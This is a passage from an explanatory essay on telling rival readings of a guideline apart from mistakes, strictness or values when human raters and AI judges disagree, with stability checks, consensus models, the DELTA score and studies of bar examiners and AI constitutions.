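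The method draws a new sample of raters from the original ones, with replacement, and clusters it. For each original group, it takes the members who made it into the sample and finds the new group most similar to them. It measures this by Jaccard similarity, applied here to sets of raters instead of sets of labels. If seven members of a group enter the sample, and the closest new group has six of them plus two outsiders, the similarity is 6/9, or 0.67. The average over many samples is the group's stability. The manual for Hennig's software, R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, recommends 100 samples and suggests thresholds for the average. A group that averages below 0.6 should not be trusted. Between 0.6 and 0.75 there may be a pattern, but it is doubtful which raters belong to it. A valid, stable group should average at least 0.75, and a highly stable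 one at least 0.85.

Sampling with replacement can pick the same rater twice. The two copies would agree perfectly and look like a tight pair, so by default the software keeps only one. The manual also warns that an inflexible method can produce stable groups that are not valid. For instance, raters who pass every reply without reading it will be grouped together in almost any sample.

An analyst can resample the cases in the same way, recalculating the distances between raters each time. Von Luxburg points out that, with either kind of resampling, a sample that is too small destroys the structure in the data, and one that is too similar to the original produces the same groups simply because the data barely changed.

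Resampled tables reuse the original labels, so a chance pattern in those labels can recur from sample to sample. A stricter check is to form the groups on half of the cases and then measure agreement within and between them on the other half. The algorithm did not use the second half, so it cannot have fitted the groups to labeling mistakes there. Bhardwaj and colleagues picked five of 14 untrained workers for their high agreement on "fair". They could have chosen the five using 50 of their 100 sentences and computed alpha on the other 50.

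A variant clusters each half separately and compares the two results. Because the group numbers are arbitrary, the comparison first matches the groups as well as possible, then counts the raters whose groups still differ. Matching lowers the disagreement expected by chance. For 20 raters in two groups, two random groupings differ on about 41% of raters after matching, rather than 50%. Lange and colleagues, in *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions*, base their method on reproducing a grouping in a second sample, and choose the number of groups that gives the smallest error.

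### Why a stable grouping can have the wrong number of groups

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál prove in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that stability is usually an unreliable way to choose $K$. The case for choosing the most stable $K$ is that if $K$ is too large, the algorithm has to split a real group, and it might split a different one each time. But for algorithms that minimise a quantity such as $Q$, and with enough data, the result is stable whenever there is a single best solution, which may be true even when $K$ is wrong.

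In a version of their example with raters, half of the raters are spread evenly between 0 and 4 on some scale, the other half between 12 and 16, and the analyst asks for three groups. Splitting the left cluster is as good as splitting the right one, so the algorithm sometimes splits one and sometimes the other. This instability correctly suggests that three is the wrong number. But if a few raters move from left to right, the right cluster becomes slightly larger, and splitting it is the single best solution. With enough raters, the algorithm then finds that solution every time, so three groups are stable even though there are still only two clusters.

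Real camps of raters are rarely the same size, so this is the normal situation. The problem is worse when raters are spread evenly along a line, because k-means then has exactly one best solution for every $K$. With enough raters, any number of types would be stable.

Instability is therefore more informative than stability. von Luxburg writes that completely unstable solutions should not be considered at all, but leaves open which stable solution to prefer. To tell whether raters fall into distinct types or along a continuum, an analyst needs to compare the data with what a continuum would produce. One way is to fit a model in which raters vary smoothly, generate label tables from it, and see whether clustering those tables gives groups as clean as the real ones. Another is to plot the raters along the main direction in which they differ and look for a gap in the middle, which would indicate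 two camps rather than a smooth range.

### One answer key or several

Anthropologists met a similar problem when they interviewed people about local knowledge, because they knew neither the right answers nor how much each person knew. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the agreement between people, provided that everyone shares one set of correct answers, called the answer key. Their method, cultural consensus theory, includes a test of that condition.

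The theory makes three assumptions: one key applies to everybody, people answer independently, and all questions are equally hard. Person $i$ knows the answer to a question with probability $D_i$, called competence, and otherwise guesses among the $L$ possible answers. Two people match for certain if both know the answer. If at least one of them guesses, they match with probability $1/L$. So

$$P(\text{match}) = D_iD_j + \frac{1 - D_iD_j}{L}$$

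For yes/no questions, doubling two people's observed agreement and subtracting 1 estimates $D_iD_j$, the product of their competences. If the theory holds, a single list of competences accounts for the whole table of corrected agreements. Factor analysis, which finds a few lists of numbers that reproduce a table, should then find one dominant factor. The first eigenvalue, which measures that factor's size, should be much larger than the second, and everyone's value on the factor should be positive. Romney and colleagues ask for a first factor "several times" as large as the next, and later users commonly accept a ratio of about three to one.

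They tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71. The method estimated each student's competence without using the answer key, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. It also recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. The exception was a statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most students wrongly believed. When most raters share a mistake, the method treats it as the correct answer.

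Two further tests came from Guatemala, where informants had sorted 27 diseases. On whether a disease is contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. On whether it needs a hot or a cold remedy, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 informants had negative values on the first factor. To check whether two cultures were mixed together, Romney and colleagues analysed the 12 informants with positive values separately. Those 12 did not share a key either, so the researchers concluded that the informants had no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies. Checking a subgroup separately is useful with raters too, because a failed test for one key can mean several keys or none.

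The condition on signs matters as much as the ratio. In the two-camp table, corrected agreement is 1 inside each camp and −1 between camps. A single factor with an eigenvalue of 6 reproduces this perfectly and leaves nothing for a second, so the ratio could not be better. But three raters have positive values on that factor and three have negative ones, which rules out a shared key.

Rival readings of a real provision probably agree on most cases, and then the test can miss them. Suppose that two readings differ on 20% of cases, that each has half of the raters, and that each rater slips on 10% of cases. Two raters with the same reading agree when both are right or both slip, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 of the time. Raters with different readings also agree on 82% of the cases where the readings coincide, but on only 18% of the others, which makes 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18, or about 0.69 overall.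 The corrected figures, 0.64 and 0.38, are all positive. If $q$ is the share of cases on which the readings differ, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second, leaving out sampling noise, is

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2} = \frac{1-q}{q}$$

which is 4 for $q = 0.2$. The raters pass the three-to-one test although they have two keys. Two equal camps will pass it whenever their readings differ on less than a quarter of the cases, and unequal camps pass even more easily. A good ratio shows that raters broadly agree, which is compatible with a consistent split over one clause or one kind of case.

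Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, replace the ratio with a check on how well the key and the competences predict people's answers. The same check can also compare one key with two. In the example, the best single key matches 82% of the individual labels, because on the disputed cases it is right for only half of the raters. Two keys, each applied to its own group of raters, match 90%.

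Anders and Batchelder extended the theory to several answer keys for yes/no questions in 2012. Anders, Alario and Batchelder, in *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*, describe software for this that also handles ratings on a scale. It estimates each subgroup's key, each person's subgroup, competence and response bias, and the difficulty of each question. The model can therefore attribute some disagreement to bias or difficulty rather than to another subgroup. However, it assigns each person to only one subgroup, and some people may use more than one key. In *When there is more than one answer key*, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues, who studied beliefs about bleeding after childbirth in Bangladesh, separately examine how far individuals draw on different cultural models. A rater might likewise apply a strict reading of a clause to one topic and a loose one to another.

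### How many cases the raters need to share

The agreement rates of 0.82 and 0.69 are long-run averages, and a real pair of raters shares a limited number of cases. Take one pair from the same group and one pair from different groups. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, of the gap between their agreement rates over $n$ shared cases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{n} + \frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{n}}$$

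With 50 cases the standard error is 0.085, so the expected gap of 0.13 is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the pair with different readings will quite often look like the more similar pair. With 200 cases the standard error halves and the gap is 3 standard errors, which is fairly safe.

Clustering compares many pairs of raters at once, which helps, but less than it would if the pairs were independent. If a rater mislabels a case by accident, the error affects that rater's comparison with every other rater.

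Most cases add only noise, because the two readings give them the same label. On the cases where the readings differ, agreement is 0.82 within a group and 0.18 across groups. With ten such cases, the number expected among 50, the gap is 3.7 standard errors, more than 200 ordinary cases give. A researcher might therefore be tempted to cluster only on the cases that split the raters.

Selecting the cases that separate two groups and then testing the groups on the same labels is circular. Suppose that four raters, Ann, Ben, Cho and Dee, share one reading and slip on 10% of cases at random. Ann and Ben will give one label while Cho and Dee give the other on 2 × 0.9² × 0.1² = 1.6% of cases, or about three in 200. Selecting only those three cases makes the raters look like two camps, with complete agreement within each and none between them, although random slips caused all the disagreement.

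The doubtful cases have to be selected without using the labels that will be grouped. An editor can pick them from the text before seeing any labels, for instance all replies that state a dose. Or one set of raters can identify the cases people disagree on, and a second set can label them.

### When most raters share few cases

Many label tables are too sparse for these comparisons. Belay and colleagues mention a sentiment dataset with more than 1,400 annotators and a hate speech dataset with more than 8,000. If $M$ cases each go to $r$ of $N$ raters, chosen at random, the average pair of raters has

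$$\frac{M\,r(r-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

cases in common. Lo and Basile's annotators of irony shared only about ten texts per pair, so a gap of 0.13 would be about two thirds of one standard error. To raise that average to 200 with five labels per text, the researchers would have needed about 54,000 texts and 270,000 labels. Twenty raters who all judge the same 200 cases provide that overlap with 4,000 labels.

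Missing labels can also create artificial groups, a risk Lo and Basile ran when they coded them as zeros. If raters work in batches and the analyst fills in every missing distance between raters with the same value, raters in the same batch look alike however they labelled.

Tian and Zhu avoided the problem by having every worker complete every task. Where that is impossible, a model can pool evidence instead of relying on separate pairs of raters. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, Gürkan and Suchow (2023) developed a consensus model that allows several answer keys, and they report that it works with sparse data. But a model fills gaps in the data using its assumptions. If it assumes that people belong to distinct subgroups, the analyst can't use its result as evidence that they do.

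Romney and colleagues give a more encouraging figure for analysts who already know which raters belong together. In their terms, a rater who gets 10% of yes/no cases wrong has a competence of 0.8, meaning the rater knows the answer to 80% of cases and guesses the other 20%, getting half of those right. At that level, 12 raters who share a reading are enough to establish, with near-perfect confidence, how it applies to almost every case they all label.

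### Patterns that belong to one person

A stable pattern in the labels may not belong to a group. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, examined two collections of sentence pairs, each labelled by four annotators who also explained every label. In the collection on whether one sentence follows from another, agreement between annotators was moderate, with kappas from 0.31 to 0.41. The annotators had visible habits. One wrote the longest explanations, and another chose "neutral" most often and made the most use of words such as "might" and "could".

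To test whether such habits last, they trained a program to guess which of the four people had produced an annotation, meaning a label with its explanation. They removed as much as they could of the content that came from the sentences, and tested the program on pairs it had not seen. From one annotation, it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. From the average of 50 annotations by one person, it was right 96.4% of the time.

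The program used the wording of the explanations, so the result doesn't show that labels alone would identify a person as well. Chen and colleagues also ran a shuffle test, randomly reassigning each item's four labels, with their explanations, among the annotators 5,000 times. The differences in writing style were much larger in the real data than in the shuffled data. Both results concern individual annotators and give no reason to think that any two of the four belong in the same group.

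If an analyst split those four people into two groups by their labels, some split would fit the labels best, and it could well reappear on new sentences because each person keeps their own habits. A split that recurs across sentences is therefore evidence that the raters are consistent. To get evidence of groups, the analyst has to test whether new raters fall into the same groups, and four people are far too few to resample.

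Another check is to have raters judge some cases twice. In the example with two readings, a rater repeats their own earlier label 82% of the time and agrees with others in their group at the same rate, because members of a group differ only by random slips. A rater who repeated 95% of their own labels but matched their closest colleagues on only 82% would have stable habits that those colleagues don't share.

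## Telling a rival reading from a mistake or a strict rater

If a grouping has passed the stability checks, the same raters keep landing in the same group as new cases come in, so something other than chance connects them. The possible causes produce different but overlapping patterns in the labels.

| Cause | Shape of the disagreement | Under other provisions | Where it falls | A rule for each group |
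|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival readings | Crossing or nested | Groups usually change | Where the text leaves a question open | Yes, and the text allows each |
| Shared misreading | Crossing or nested | Groups usually change | Also where the text gives an answer | Yes, but the text excludes at least one |
| Strictness | Nested | Same groups | Borderline cases | No, one group just flags more |
| Values | Often crossing | Same groups wherever the topic recurs | Cases that touch the value | Yes, but about the topic and not the wording |
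| Careless labelling | Nested if some raters pass everything | Same groups | Anywhere | "Always pass", or none |

### Crossing and nested disagreement

A disagreement between two raters is crossing when each flags cases that the other passes. It is nested when one rater flags everything the other flags, plus other cases. In the two-camp table on medical advice, raters 1 and 4 have a crossing disagreement because each flags three replies that the other passes.

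Strictness produces nesting, but real raters slip, so even a lenient rater will sometimes flag a reply that a strict one passes. The strictness model, which adds a case's severity $\theta$ to a rater's strictness $s$, predicts how often. Let $j$ be the stricter rater and $k$ the more lenient one. For any case $i$, the chance that only $j$ flags it, divided by the chance that only $k$ does, is

$$\frac{P_{ij}(1-P_{ik})}{P_{ik}(1-P_{ij})} = \frac{e^{\theta_i+s_j}}{e^{\theta_i+s_k}} = e^{s_j-s_k}$$

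The severity of the case cancels out of the ratio. For raters with strictness 1.5 and −1.5, the ratio is $e^3$, or about 20. If those two disagree on 42 replies, the strict rater should have flagged about 40 of them and the lenient rater about two, whether the replies are mild or serious.

The analyst can test this by sorting the replies by content, without looking at the labels, and comparing the ratio within each kind. If one rater does nearly all the extra flagging on replies about the user's own condition, and the other does nearly all of it on replies that name a dose, no pair of strictness scores can explain the pattern.

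When two groups' labels cross, with each group flagging items the other passes, this is evidence only against the explanation that one group is stricter. Labels can also cross because the groups have different values, as when one objects to attacks on religion and the other to sexist jokes, or because each group misunderstands a different half of a rule.

Nesting, where one group flags everything another group flags and more, is harder to interpret. Suppose one group takes "personal medical advice" to mean advice about this user, and flags replies 1 to 3. Another takes it to mean any advice a person could act on, and flags all six, because a verdict on the user's rash is also something to act on. A lenient group and a strict group who read the phrase the same way would produce the same table. The three groups in the bird experiment by Welinder and colleagues also nest perfectly, although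 the workers seem to have differed over what a duck is, not over how readily they said yes.

Many disputes about rules concern how broadly to interpret a word, so broad and narrow readings are probably common. A test that treated all nested disagreement as strictness would miss them.

### One provision or several

To identify strictness, an analyst has to see the same raters apply other provisions. Suppose that three raters each judge 100 replies under three rules and flag these numbers:

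| | Medical advice | Insults | Private addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reader of "personal" | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Broad reader of "personal" | 40 | 15 | 12 |
| Strict rater | 40 | 30 | 25 |

With only the column on medical advice, nobody could tell the broad reader from the strict rater. The model makes the reason clear if we add a term $g_{jp}$ for rater $j$'s particular departure under provision $p$:

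$$\ln\frac{P_{ijp}}{1-P_{ijp}} = \theta_i + s_j + g_{jp}$$

Labels from a single provision depend only on the sum $s_j + g_{jp}$, so collecting more of them cannot separate the two terms. Two provisions are barely enough. If a rater flags more than others under one provision and as many as others under the second, the rater may read the first broadly, or may be strict in general and read the second narrowly. With five or six provisions, it is easier to identify the one the rater reads differently.

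The test has two further limits. Some raters may read every rule by its wording and others every rule by its purpose, as in the dispute over whether a reply that explains CPR breaks OpenAI's clause on imminent harm. The same groups would then appear under many provisions, even though they disagree about what the text of each one requires. A difference in values may also show up under just one provision because no other rule in the set covers the same topic.

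### Where the text is silent

Raters with rival readings should disagree mostly about cases that the guideline leaves open. To use this as evidence, someone has to identify those cases from the text before seeing the labels.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, show how to find a gap in a rubric's text without any labels. In their example, a user asks how to get to campus. Reply A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while reply B makes one short recommendation. Of the rubric's four criteria, reply A meets the two on options and cost, and reply B meets the two on choosing one option and being brief. The rubric gives no weights. If the first two criteria weigh 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. Both weightings fit the rubric, so raters who prefer A and raters who prefer B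 have all followed it.

Pan and colleagues then tested AI judges on a rule that closes the gap. The judges saw which of two replies was better on each of five criteria. If each reply was better on at least one criterion, they had to answer that the winner was undetermined, and they were told not to decide by majority. Six models with downloadable weights still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such pairs. They got all 2,855 control pairs right, so they weren't answering at random.

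Many of the picks depended on which reply came first. GLM-4-9B, the least consistent model, picked a winner in 1,091 pairs but picked the same reply in only 176 of them when the researchers swapped the order. Across the six models, 577 picks stayed the same after the swap, and all of them were for the reply that was better on more criteria.

Those 577 picks come from a shared misreading, because the instructions rule out the interpretation behind them. They look like a rival reading because they are consistent, five models share the pattern, it appears on only one kind of case, and a few words describe the rule those models followed. The misreading also seems easy to correct. Three models that reasoned before answering, two of them from the original six, broke the instructions' rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on a similar test.

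A rule that fits a group's labels is not enough to show that the group has a rival reading of the guideline. Some DICES raters judged the wrong text, and Oesterling and colleagues could describe that mistake as a rule too.

A guideline can have rival readings even if raters rarely all choose different labels. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used about 50 pilot samples to repair its guidelines and then had five people label each item. All five gave different labels on only about 1% of items. The researchers conclude that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreement, because unclear guidelines would have led to more random divergence. But two rival readings produce splits such as three against two, which a count of five-way splits cannot detect.

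Missing information in a case can also be mistaken for a gap in the guideline, as in the tweet about Jordan. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) calls the missing information impossibility and the gap in the guideline ambiguity. An analyst should set impossible cases aside before concluding that a cluster of disagreement comes from a gap in the guideline.

### A score for disagreement over a policy

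In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) score the ambiguity of a policy, meaning a provision such as one rule in a university's speech code. Their measure, DELTA, is based on how much a chosen set of raters disagree about how the policy applies to a chosen set of cases.

Each rater answers two yes/no questions about each case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? The rater's judgment $x$ is 1 for "permitted and not prohibited", 0 for "prohibited and not permitted", and 0.5 if the rater answers yes to both or no to both. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the rule is that students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself. A rater may feel that the rule neither permits nor prohibits this, which makes the judgment 0.5.

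Let $\bar x$ be the average judgment of all raters on one case. If each $x$ is the probability that a rater would rule "permitted", two independent verdicts from the pool conflict with probability $2\bar x(1-\bar x)$. This is at most one half, so Dong and colleagues double it to get a score between 0 and 1:

$$d = 4\,\bar x\,(1-\bar x)$$

If 24 of 30 raters say the policy permits a case and the other six say the policy prohibits it, $\bar x$ is 0.8 and $d$ is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64. A policy's DELTA score is the average of $d$ over all cases.

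The score splits exactly into two parts. With $\ell$ raters, and $s^2$ for the variance of their judgments,

$$d = \underbrace{\frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} x_k(1-x_k)}_{\text{within raters}} + \underbrace{4s^2}_{\text{between raters}}$$

If all 30 raters answer 0.5, $d$ is 1 and comes entirely from the within-rater part, because nobody can tell what the policy implies. If 15 answer 1 and 15 answer 0, $d$ is also 1 but comes entirely from the between-rater part. If ten raters give each of the answers 0, 0.5 and 1, the within-rater part is 1/3 and the between-rater part is 2/3. A high within-rater part suggests to an editor that the policy does not cover the case, while confident rival readings would appear in the between-rater part.

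The between-rater part does not show who agrees with whom. In both the two-camp table and the mixed table, every reply splits the raters three to three, so both tables score 1, and the whole score comes from the between-rater part. Differences in strictness also raise the score. If half of the raters are lenient and flag a borderline case 18% of the time, and the other half are strict and flag it 82% of the time, $\bar x$ will be close to 0.5 and $d$ close to 1. DELTA therefore measures how much raters disagree and counts all of it as ambiguity, including disagreement that comes from strictness, values or a shared mistake.

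Dong and colleagues do use groups in another part of their work, where they construct policies that sound vague but cause no disagreement, and policies that sound precise but divide people. Their design has two groups of raters and four cases, which the table below illustrates with invented rules for a chatbot. Groups 1 and 2 read the rule on medical advice as the two camps do.

| Reply | "Treat users decently": group 1 | Group 2 | "Do not give personal medical advice": group 1 | Group 2 |
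|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, says the user's rash can wait | – | – | F | – |
| Rude, says the user's rash can wait | F | F | F | – |
| Polite, names the usual adult dose | – | – | – | F |
| Rude, names the usual adult dose | F | F | – | F |

Decency is the vaguer notion, but the groups agree on all four replies and the rule scores 0. The rule on medical advice scores 1, and the groups cross. The design is valuable because it combines two tests. Strictness can't explain the crossing on medical advice, and the same people agree on decency, so the split does not follow them everywhere.

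The researchers based their real example on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, and expanded it to 20 policies, 32 cases and 30 personas played by an AI model. DELTA ranked the ten policies meant to produce agreement as the ten least ambiguous. AI judges that rated the policies directly from their wording put them in nearly the reverse order. This is good evidence that how a rule sounds is a poor guide to how people will apply it. But the researchers wrote the two interpretations into the personas, so the result isn't evidence that real people divide this way.

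They also required a written reason for each group's verdict on each case, and rejected examples in which either group looked irrational. This checks whether both interpretations are defensible, which people have to judge by reading the policy.

For real respondents, Dong and colleagues propose sorting people by their answers to a few anchor items, cases chosen to reveal how someone interprets the policy. The sorting can use a fixed scoring rule, clustering or latent-class analysis (a statistical method that assigns people to hidden types). They then want high agreement within groups and high disagreement between groups on the anchor items, and the same assignments on items held back from the sorting. These criteria establish that the groups exist, but a shared misreading of the policy would also meet all of them.

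Dong and colleagues did not apply this procedure to their own survey. They wrote 20 policies on campus speech, ranging from "The university affirms its commitment to truth" to a version of the legal test for incitement, and paraphrased 20 real controversies as cases. Thirty Americans, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, rated each policy. Dong and colleagues told them to apply the policy as a referee applies the rules of a game and to set aside their own views of the speech. They then ranked the policies by how much these people disagreed and by how much simulated raters disagreed. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.48, which they call moderate.

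The simulated raters had a somewhat different task, which may have lowered the correlation. An AI model played stakeholders with opposing interests and answered from each one's "own point of view", so their disagreements probably involve more conflict over values than disagreements among people told to act as referees.

The researchers computed disagreement among the survey respondents but never clustered them. Each respondent saw only two policies, too few to test well whether the same groups recur. The only real people in the study who belonged to groups were users of Pol.is, an online platform for public consultations, which had clustered them by their votes on political statements. Those groups reflect opinions, and the votes don't show how anyone reads a rule.

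### Three examiners and 26 AI judges

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing real experts disagreeing over a gap in a rule. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 AI models graded the same 15 Thai bar examination essays, written by five candidates on three questions. Every grader had the question, a model answer and the official grading regulation. The examiners did not discuss their standards beforehand.

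The regulation bases the score on whether the final answer is right and how good the reasoning is. A right final answer gets 0–1 points if the reasoning is unusable, 2–5 if it is somewhat acceptable, 5–6 if acceptable, 7–8 if good and 9–10 if very good. The regulation does not define these terms for reasoning quality.

On the ten answers to questions 1 and 3, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 both for the examiners and for the three AI judges that the researchers studied most closely. On the five answers to question 2, it was −0.34 for the examiners and 0.68 for the same AI judges.

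Question 2 concerns a company that had registered a change of directors, which the official gazette had not yet published. Two of the former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The seller can make the company pay, because section 1023/1 of the commercial code protects people who deal with a company in good faith. Three candidates reached that result but, according to the researchers, did not name the section, and the regulation does not specify how many marks to deduct for that omission. Those three answers caused the collapse in the examiners' alpha, which was 0.73 on the other 12.

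| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed answer 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Disputed answer 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Disputed answer 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Average of the other 12 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.21 | 6.25 |

Examiner A probably held a particular view about the missing section. A scored all three disputed answers lower than B and C did, averaging more than five points below each of them. On the other 12 answers, A averaged less than one point below each colleague, and scored six lower than B did, four the same and two higher. A strict examiner would also score the disputed answers lower, but general strictness can't account for the much smaller gap on the other 12.

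Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both views legitimate. A thinks an answer that omits the decisive section has unusable reasoning, while B and C think it is still a good answer that deserves a lower mark. The regulation doesn't specify how many points an omission should lose, but A's marks may be harsher than it allows. Under the regulation, graders must score each issue in a question separately. The model answer gives five of the ten points to another issue, a purchase by the new directors, which does not depend on section 1023/1. The first candidate also got that issue right, but A gave the answer 1 out of 10.

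A's marks don't clearly follow a single rule either. A objects to the missing section in the first answer, but objects in the second that the candidate reached the right conclusion "by a wrong route". The third mark, a 2, means "somewhat acceptable", not "unusable".

A is one examiner, not a group of raters, so the study can't show whether other examiners share A's view. It also can't show whether A would give the same marks again, which studies rarely test. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in a computational linguistics archive, of which 56 measured whether annotators repeat their own labels. With only 15 answers, the estimate of agreement between the examiners is also imprecise. Their alpha on all 15 was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.71.

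None of the 26 AI judges reproduced A's view. On the three disputed answers, 22 of them averaged at least 5, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues count as siding with B and C, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. The remaining judge, GPT-5.4 Nano, is a small model and averaged 2.33. It scored two of the answers 1 and 0.5, much as A did, but scored the third 5.5. Its scores on all 15 answers correlated with A's at only 0.22.

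The 22 judges did not all share B and C's reading. Only 16 had averages between 6 and 8, the range of B and C's marks. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro placed the first disputed answer in the "acceptable" category, between A's view and that of B and C. A judge can also give marks close to a group's without sharing its interpretation. GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 7.83 on the disputed answers, but its marks on all 15 answers correlated with B's at −0.21, because it rewarded a right conclusion almost regardless of the reasoning.

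Testing a provision with AI judges alone can miss a rival reading. The three main AI judges agreed fairly well on question 2, so their labels would have given little sign of the disagreement among the human experts. Choosing AI judges by how well they agree with a human majority makes this problem worse, because it filters out any judge that reads the rule as the minority does. Finding no stable groups among AI judges is therefore weak evidence that a provision is clear, just as stable groups are uncertain evidence of ambiguity.

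### What more labels cannot settle

Suppose one version of a guideline says only "do not give personal medical advice", and another adds "you may give general information about doses". Raters 4 to 6 might flag every reply that names a dose under either version, and do so under the second because they overlooked the added sentence. The label table would then be the same for both versions, even though these raters have an arguable reading of "personal" under the first and are wrong under the second.

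Labels can therefore show that two groups follow two consistent answer keys, but they can't show that the text permits both. Let $K$ stand for the pair of keys that the groups use. Once $K$ is fixed, the labels depend on the keys and on the raters' slips, whether or not the text allows both keys. So

$$P(\text{labels} \mid \text{text permits both}) = \sum_K P(\text{labels} \mid K)\,P(K \mid \text{text permits both})$$

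The corresponding formula for a text that excludes one key has the same first factor, $P(\text{labels} \mid K)$. As labels accumulate, only one pair of keys continues to fit, and the ratio between the two probabilities settles at

$$\frac{P(K \mid \text{text permits both})}{P(K \mid \text{text excludes one})}$$

This ratio measures how much more often such a pair of keys arises from an open text than from a misread one. More labels from the same groups cannot change it.

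An example with invented numbers shows what the labels can achieve. Suppose that an analyst finds two stable groups that cross under one provision only. Leave aside strictness and values, and suppose that this pattern has a probability of 0.6 if the groups hold rival readings, 0.4 if one of them shares a misreading, and 0.02 if the raters were careless. If the three explanations were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule divides each number by their sum, 1.02:

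| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of the pattern | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival readings | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| Shared misreading | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Carelessness | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The labels have almost ruled out carelessness, which was as likely as the other explanations at the start, but rival readings are only one and a half times as likely as a shared misreading. New batches of cases aren't independent evidence about the text, because the groups apply the same keys to each batch. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each new batch would therefore be a mistake, and after ten batches it would give odds of about 58 to 1.

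The starting probabilities matter more, and they depend on the provision's wording. If the guideline contains a sentence that seems to exclude one of the keys, the analyst might begin with 0.1 for rival readings, 0.8 for a shared misreading and 0.1 for carelessness. With the same labels, these probabilities become about 0.16, 0.84 and 0.01. To tell these explanations apart more reliably, the analyst needs evidence beyond the label table, such as the raters' reasons, the labels they give to the same cases some weeks later, and what happens to the groups when an editor rewords the provision.

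## Rater groups and written rules for AI behaviour

No published study appears to have clustered human raters by how they apply a provision of a published AI specification. Researchers who study these specifications mostly use AI judges, usually three to five, and collect too few human labels to show groups of raters.

Ahmed and colleagues come closest to a study that could group raters by how they read written rules for AI behaviour. Alongside their AI judges, they paid three annotators to mark 60 replies as compliant or noncompliant with statements from OpenAI's Model Spec. Cohen's kappa was 0.23 for one pair of annotators, 0.01 for another and −0.02 for the third. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low values to most of the replies being compliant, but values near zero still mean that agreement was no better than chance. Three raters are too few to reveal groups, and each statement came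 with only three replies.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception among AI agents, found a clearer split, though not over a published specification. An AI scorer and 247 people applied the same written definitions to conversations, and the researchers read 48 of the disagreements. For three persuasion techniques, the scorer tended to follow the examples attached to the definitions, which were somewhat broader than the definitions themselves, while the people tended to follow the definitions. Each side's rule can be stated in a sentence, and OpenAI's Spec also combines rules with examples. But the split was between people and one AI model, and the people hardly shared a single reading themselves, with a kappa of 0.27 on the conversations that two of them rated.

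### Twelve instructions for reading one rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure how much room such rules leave for interpretation. The researchers took 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and rephrased each as a requirement for a reply ("Your response must ..."). AI judges then decided whether replies in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, complied.

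He and colleagues define ambiguity through a set of "reasonable interpreters". A way of interpreting is reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has legal or practical support, and leads to a verdict without contradicting itself. If $P(y)$ is the share of these interpreters who reach verdict $y$ on a conversation, the rule's ambiguity in that conversation is the entropy

$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

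With two possible verdicts, the entropy $D$ is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. Among five interpreters, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. Like Fleiss' kappa, $D$ uses only the number of verdicts of each kind, so it cannot detect groups of interpreters.

In one experiment, five AI models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, applied 56 rules to conversations. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Some of this dissent could come from random error rather than ambiguous rules. If each model errs at random on 10% of clear cases, at least one of the five will dissent on 41% of them. Random error is a less likely explanation for two of the rules, on which the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations. The models would have to err independently in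 about a third of all judgments to disagree that often.

Those two rules require a reply to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". A reply that explains how to bake bread does neither. Judges therefore had to decide whether a reply breaks a rule that is irrelevant to the conversation, and the rules don't cover this case. He et al. note that training methods built on constitutions do not check whether a rule applies. If this is the main source of the disagreement, one general sentence on how to treat irrelevant rules would remove much of it.

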